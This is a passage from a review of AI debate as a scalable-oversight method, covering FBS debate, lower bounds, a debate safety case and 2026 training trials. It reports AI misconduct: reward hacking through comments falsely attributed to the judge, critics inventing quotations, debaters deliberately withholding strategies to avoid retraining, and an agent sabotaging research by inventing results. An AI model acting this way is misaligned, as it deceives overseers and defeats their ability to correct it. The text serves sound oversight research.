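A more practical problem is the amount of computation Bob needs. The bound on it grows as 2^(3q) for q subclaims, because he has to represent a distribution over all 2^q combinations of answers. This factor is about a billion with ten subclaims and more than 10^89 with 99. Arguments therefore have to be narrow, even though votes over many pieces of evidence tend to be stable.

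Long chains of reasoning do badly for another reason. The halving game has q = 2, and both halves must be right, so ρ is also 2. Over 20 splits, ρ^d is 1,048,576, the number of steps in the program. The training signal is then no better than what Bob would get by picking steps at random, so the protocol has no advantage over exhaustive search.

### How much this resolves

Brown-Cohen and Irving say in their post that the paper leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Beth Barnes commented that she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She had always thought of the problem as one of completeness, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look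 the same. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had given in 2020.

In the factoring example, for instance, if the number is prime, Alice's argument that no range contains a factor is a true conjunction. Its ρ equals the number of ranges, so Bob can doubt the whole argument while doubting each range only slightly. Alice would need a different kind of argument, and some true claims may not have one.

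Irving replied that he agreed, and that the UK AI Security Institute hoped to see more debate experiments with people and to build more datasets that test for obfuscation. His colleague Jacob Pfau was less ready to concede the point. He suggested that most people who knew of the problem might not have realised that it threatened only completeness, and that the paper should significantly change their views.

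Barnes still saw two ways debate might work. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, because people can usually find a short and stable argument for what they know. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Second, a future protocol might identify when the debaters would know where any flaw in an argument lay, and accept large, fragile arguments only in those cases.

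The 2025 paper also relied on independent evidence to make arguments stable. Alice would support each basic claim with many separate pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. Ten studies that use the same faulty dataset may look like ten separate votes but all be wrong, so the vote gives the wrong answer. The method's safety therefore also depends on independence.

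Independent evidence may be hard even to imagine for questions of taste. Pfau suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, with a judge who can't see the proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. It isn't clear what ten independent reasons for calling one proof more natural would be.

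### FBS debate

Three months after the correction, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The paper builds on the fact that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity (FBS), a quantity from query complexity, the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask to reach an answer.

In FBS debate, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Her answers must support the claim under the agreed rule. If Bob can then show that the argument's ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on it. After d rounds, the judge checks Alice's answer to the last subclaim. Bob never has to estimate probabilities.

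Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if a majority of published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of finding a false answer. If he checks 16, his chance of finding one is over 99%.

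If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the majority. A random pick may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding that error, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be certain of finding it. ρ is 50 in this case, compared with about 4 for the larger majority. If ρ were limited to 4, Alice would lose for making such a fragile argument, even if it were true.

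For other rules, Bob finds the sampling probabilities by solving a linear program, a type of optimization problem. He gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, making the total weight as small as possible while ensuring that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total is ρ. He then picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's claim is false, correcting all her false answers would change the conclusion, so their combined weight is at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

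The chance of staying on a false answer through all d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 subclaims per split, a ρ of 4 and three levels, the full argument has 970,299 smallest claims, but each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. A single debate is therefore weak evidence for the judge, since a lying Alice may win 63 out of 64. Repeating the debate 293 times catches the lie with 99% probability.

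This guarantee is worst-case, meaning it holds for every false claim rather than on average over many questions. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, so it is each one's best choice whatever the other does. An honest Alice always wins if she has a suitable argument and can answer its subclaims, and Bob can use the same sampling procedure against every Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than aiming for a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

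Bob's computation in each round consists of solving the linear program. Li and colleagues describe his strategy as efficiently computable but give no running time. The program has one weight per subclaim but can have up to 2^q conditions, one for each set of answers that would change the conclusion. For a majority vote he doesn't need to solve it, because he can give every favourable vote the same weight. For a complicated rule with many subclaims, the amount of computation could be a serious obstacle.

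### The lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If the best available argument for a claim has a value of ρ at every split, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgement on the order of ρ^d times to decide the claim reliably. With a ρ of 4 and ten levels, they need more than a million consultations to be right 99% of the time. The bound holds even if they can see the whole argument in advance and choose each question based on earlier answers.

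The proof works by placing errors where the judge is unlikely to look. Whatever questions the judge tends to ask, some set of answers would reverse the conclusion if they were wrong, yet m questions have at most an m/ρ^d chance of including any of them. The judge therefore can't distinguish a correct argument from one with errors in that set unless m is close to ρ^d. The proof assumes that each of the smallest claims concerns a different question. The bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate, because although the judge makes only one judgement, Bob still has to go through the entire argument.

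Methods without a second debater also need stability. The single-model method from Chen and colleagues requires that an answer survive errors in a fraction ε of all the human judgements, and Li and colleagues show that this implies a ρ of at most about 1/ε. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of checking by restoring the model to a saved state before each question, much as in cross-examination. In an experiment with an image classifier in place of human judgement, the verifier consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times to check computations that used it up to 67 million times. But the method has the same robustness requirement, and it fails if the model can store information somewhere that rewinding doesn't erase.

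A protocol would have to drop one of the bound's assumptions to get past it. The main assumption is that human judgement is a black box, which debaters can question but not look inside. Computer scientists have built much stronger proof systems for ordinary programs by using the programs' code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that this would work for human judgement. Chen and colleagues offer a partial way round the assumption. If the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple algebraic formula that relates them to one another, their verifier needs to look up only one answer, even for a fragile computation. A database can be converted into this form, but they don't show how to convert a person's judgements.

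Li and colleagues also ask whether Bob could make better use of his own abilities. FBS debate protects him from obfuscation by letting him win without knowing which subclaims are false. But it also means he picks at random even when he could recognise the false one.

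## What trials with language models show

The theorems about prover-estimator and FBS debate describe what skilled debaters would do. They do not establish whether training produces such debaters, or whether the judge judges the last claim correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate.

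A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. In this one, an AI company uses an agent for its own AI research, and the agent might sabotage the work, for example by inventing results. The agent runs in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The case rests on four claims:

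1. Training has taught the debaters to play the game nearly as well as possible.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. This fraction stays small once the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Theorems about debate mainly support the second claim. The first also needs "exploration guarantees," Buhl and colleagues' term for evidence that the debaters aren't deliberately avoiding a winning strategy to keep training from reinforcing it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this but don't yet know how to do it reliably. For the third claim, the company would keep running debates on the agent's outputs and retraining it while it is in use. The fourth holds only where a few bad actions can't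 cause much damage.

The second claim also depends on good human input. Random mistakes by judges should average out during training, but systematic ones won't, and a model that imitates the judges could add its own. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination's protection against words that change meaning between subclaims. Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank and said nobody could yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch.

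The sketch covers only systems slightly more capable than people. Superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, is a harder problem. Irving, by then chief scientist at an organisation called Resolution, debated it publicly in August 2026 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. In gustaf's (2026) record of the debate, *Transcript*, Yudkowsky expects superalignment to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

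### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested the first claim by training language models to play a simplified version of prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge, checking the last claim several times and taking a majority vote.

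Both players began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gives and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). A perfect estimator scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. They trained the prover with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts and reinforces the better ones. They updated the estimator at every step and the prover at every fifth step, roughly as the theory recommends.

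Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much in up to 100 training steps. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far the prover had moved from the original model barely changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to train for 120 steps. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the second had little to do with the first. The estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50%, even though it had the passage.

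Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't automatically become something models can learn, and call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment is weak evidence for this. They trained the estimator on the judge models' verdicts, not on the game's rewards, so its failure can't be due to those rewards. The estimator had more direct feedback than Bob would get in the real protocol and still didn't improve, which suggests the model was too weak or the verdicts too noisy. The prover had hardly changed, so the experiment couldn't show how the game's incentives would eventually affect its behavior.

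The debates were also shallow, with few subclaims, and Guan and Hou didn't test for obfuscated arguments. In his reply to Barnes, Irving had similarly called earlier experiments on debate and related methods "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". The trial does suggest that small models can't split claims sensibly and don't easily learn the skill from rewards. Guan and Hou propose first checking the judge's reliability, then collecting good decompositions and training the estimator on them, and finally training both players together.

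### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

Larger models have learned from a simpler form of debate that has no subclaims. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The model learned both to write solutions, as Alice, and to criticise them, as Bob. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same during training and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

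For comparison, the Google DeepMind team trained Alice alone against the same judge. This led to reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or Bob, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

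Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when she trained alone, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy holding steady after the peak instead of falling. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

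Bob learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, so the team limited them to between 50 and 150 words. He still used bold type and capital letters. When the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply in these debates brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. A reply made no difference when the judge was normal.

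In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob doesn't have to be honest, because developers would only use Alice's first answer. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They acknowledge that the word limit may stop Bob from explaining subtle flaws.

Kenton and colleagues ran two more experiments that bear on the assumptions in the safety case. In one, they told Alice to give wrong answers, and training still brought her accuracy to about its usual peak. This is encouraging, but a model that deliberately avoids being retrained would be a much greater obstacle than an instruction to lie. In the other, they trained Bob using the correct answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

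The rules required the judge to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, which is harder than ruling only on the disputed step, as a judge would in recursive debate. A solution with a mistake can still end with the right number, so even when Bob found a real flaw, the judge might have to solve the whole problem.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar trial in 2026 with an open model, Qwen3-30B, and easier mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob learned to fool the judge with spurious criticisms and reward hacking got worse. Accuracy can improve even as the judge gets worse, as long as correct solutions still win more often than wrong ones. Because the starting model could already solve most of the problems, Wells and colleagues limited how much it could reason, a setup Kenton and colleagues consider less realistic. The debaters in this trial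 also argued about whole solutions and didn't split them into subclaims.

### More turns and stronger critics

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute called best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and the experimenters keep the one the judge scores highest. This imitates the pressure of training without changing the model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500 per question. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, from programming, formal mathematics and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

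In programming without a critic, picking the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped with the puzzles but lowered accuracy in formal mathematics, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate. Arcadia Alignment calls debates with more turns "deeper", but this differs from depth in a recursive debate because every turn is still about the whole solution. The group names protocols that split problems into subclaims as a next step.

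Selecting the strongest critiques against the proposer made no measurable difference to accuracy compared with using ordinary ones. If this holds in general, much of the benefit of debate comes from having any critic at all, and developers might not need to train an opponent.

In preliminary runs, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues found no improvement over training Alice alone when the critic didn't learn alongside her. The results may differ because best-of-N never updates the model. It can pick a solution that happens to get past the critic, but Alice can't learn a trick that works on the same critic across thousands of questions. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation and adds that its questions may have been too easy, or the selection too weak, for a stronger critic to matter.

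### When a debate helps the judge

Debate can provide a good training signal only if the judge uses the arguments. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this without training any models. A strong model proposed a solution, and another copy of it agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. Both could then add rebuttals before a weaker model judged. The comparison was consultancy, in which the judge sees only what the proposer writes.

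Debate helped in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. On logic puzzles, with Gemini 3.1 Pro arguing and Gemini 3 Flash judging, the judge's score rose from 0.77 to 0.91. The score is macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. On programming problems, with the much smaller Qwen3-4B as judge, the score stayed at 0.74. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge could check the critic's reasoning instead of just summarising it.

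Even capable judges often seemed to accept whatever the critic concluded. One of them, Qwen3.5-35B, had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this difference is probably because questions the critic gets wrong are also harder for the judge. Rebuttals added almost nothing. A reader objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't really an opponent, and that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader".

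People may benefit from debate more consistently than AI models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people and several AI models as judges. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, and another copy argued for a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

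Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy after consultancy was about 50%. The improvement from debate is substantial, but 57.6% is not far above chance. Combining several people's independent judgements and weighting them by confidence worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The AI judges gave mixed results when Carro and colleagues didn't assign them any beliefs in advance. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges already knew many of the facts and so had less to gain. The difference still matters because the safety case relies on a model to imitate human judges during training, and good human judgement won't help if that model reacts differently to the same arguments.

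Adding more AI judges didn't solve the problem. In discussions among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the correct view gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a lone judge with the wrong view. When the panel mixed different models, lone judges with the wrong view gave it up more often than those with the correct view. The judges in all these tests considered whole claims. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues tested whether a judge does better on the small claim left at the end of a recursive debate.

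### Learning what the judge accepts

Most theoretical work on debate assumes that the debaters know how the judge will decide. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that this leaves out how the debaters learn to predict the judge. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions. For each question, the proposer gives an answer, the two sides argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters have to work out from these verdicts what the judge accepts, and they never see the correct answers.

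In one example, the same question comes up every time, with two possible answers and two possible arguments. Only one of the arguments settles the question. If the proposer uses the other, the judge accepts whichever answer the responder indicates. The proposer has a one in four chance of starting with both the wrong answer and the wrong argument. If the responder doesn't contest it, the proposer wins, so it has no reason to change and stays wrong permanently.

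Such a passive responder is still optimal if the goal is to minimise losses in the worst case, where the proposer always has an unbeatable argument and every strategy loses every time. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose minimising regret, which counts only the losses the responder could have avoided. A responder with this goal contests every answer, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

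In another example, debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that training cooperative debaters deserves more attention. But their cooperative debaters share the goal of finding the truth, and debate was originally made adversarial because developers can't assume that debaters have this goal.

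Lechner and colleagues also show that a judge's errors can lead debaters to make many more mistakes of their own. Suppose the debaters would make at most d mistakes while learning from a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, then on some problems any debaters will make mistakes in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from k errors, it can keep its number of mistakes close to k over a long run. If d is 10, wrong verdicts on 1% of questions could lead to wrong answers on roughly 10%. This is a worst case for an abstract learner. In the Google DeepMind trial, debate kept Alice's accuracy near its peak even though the judge was far from perfect.
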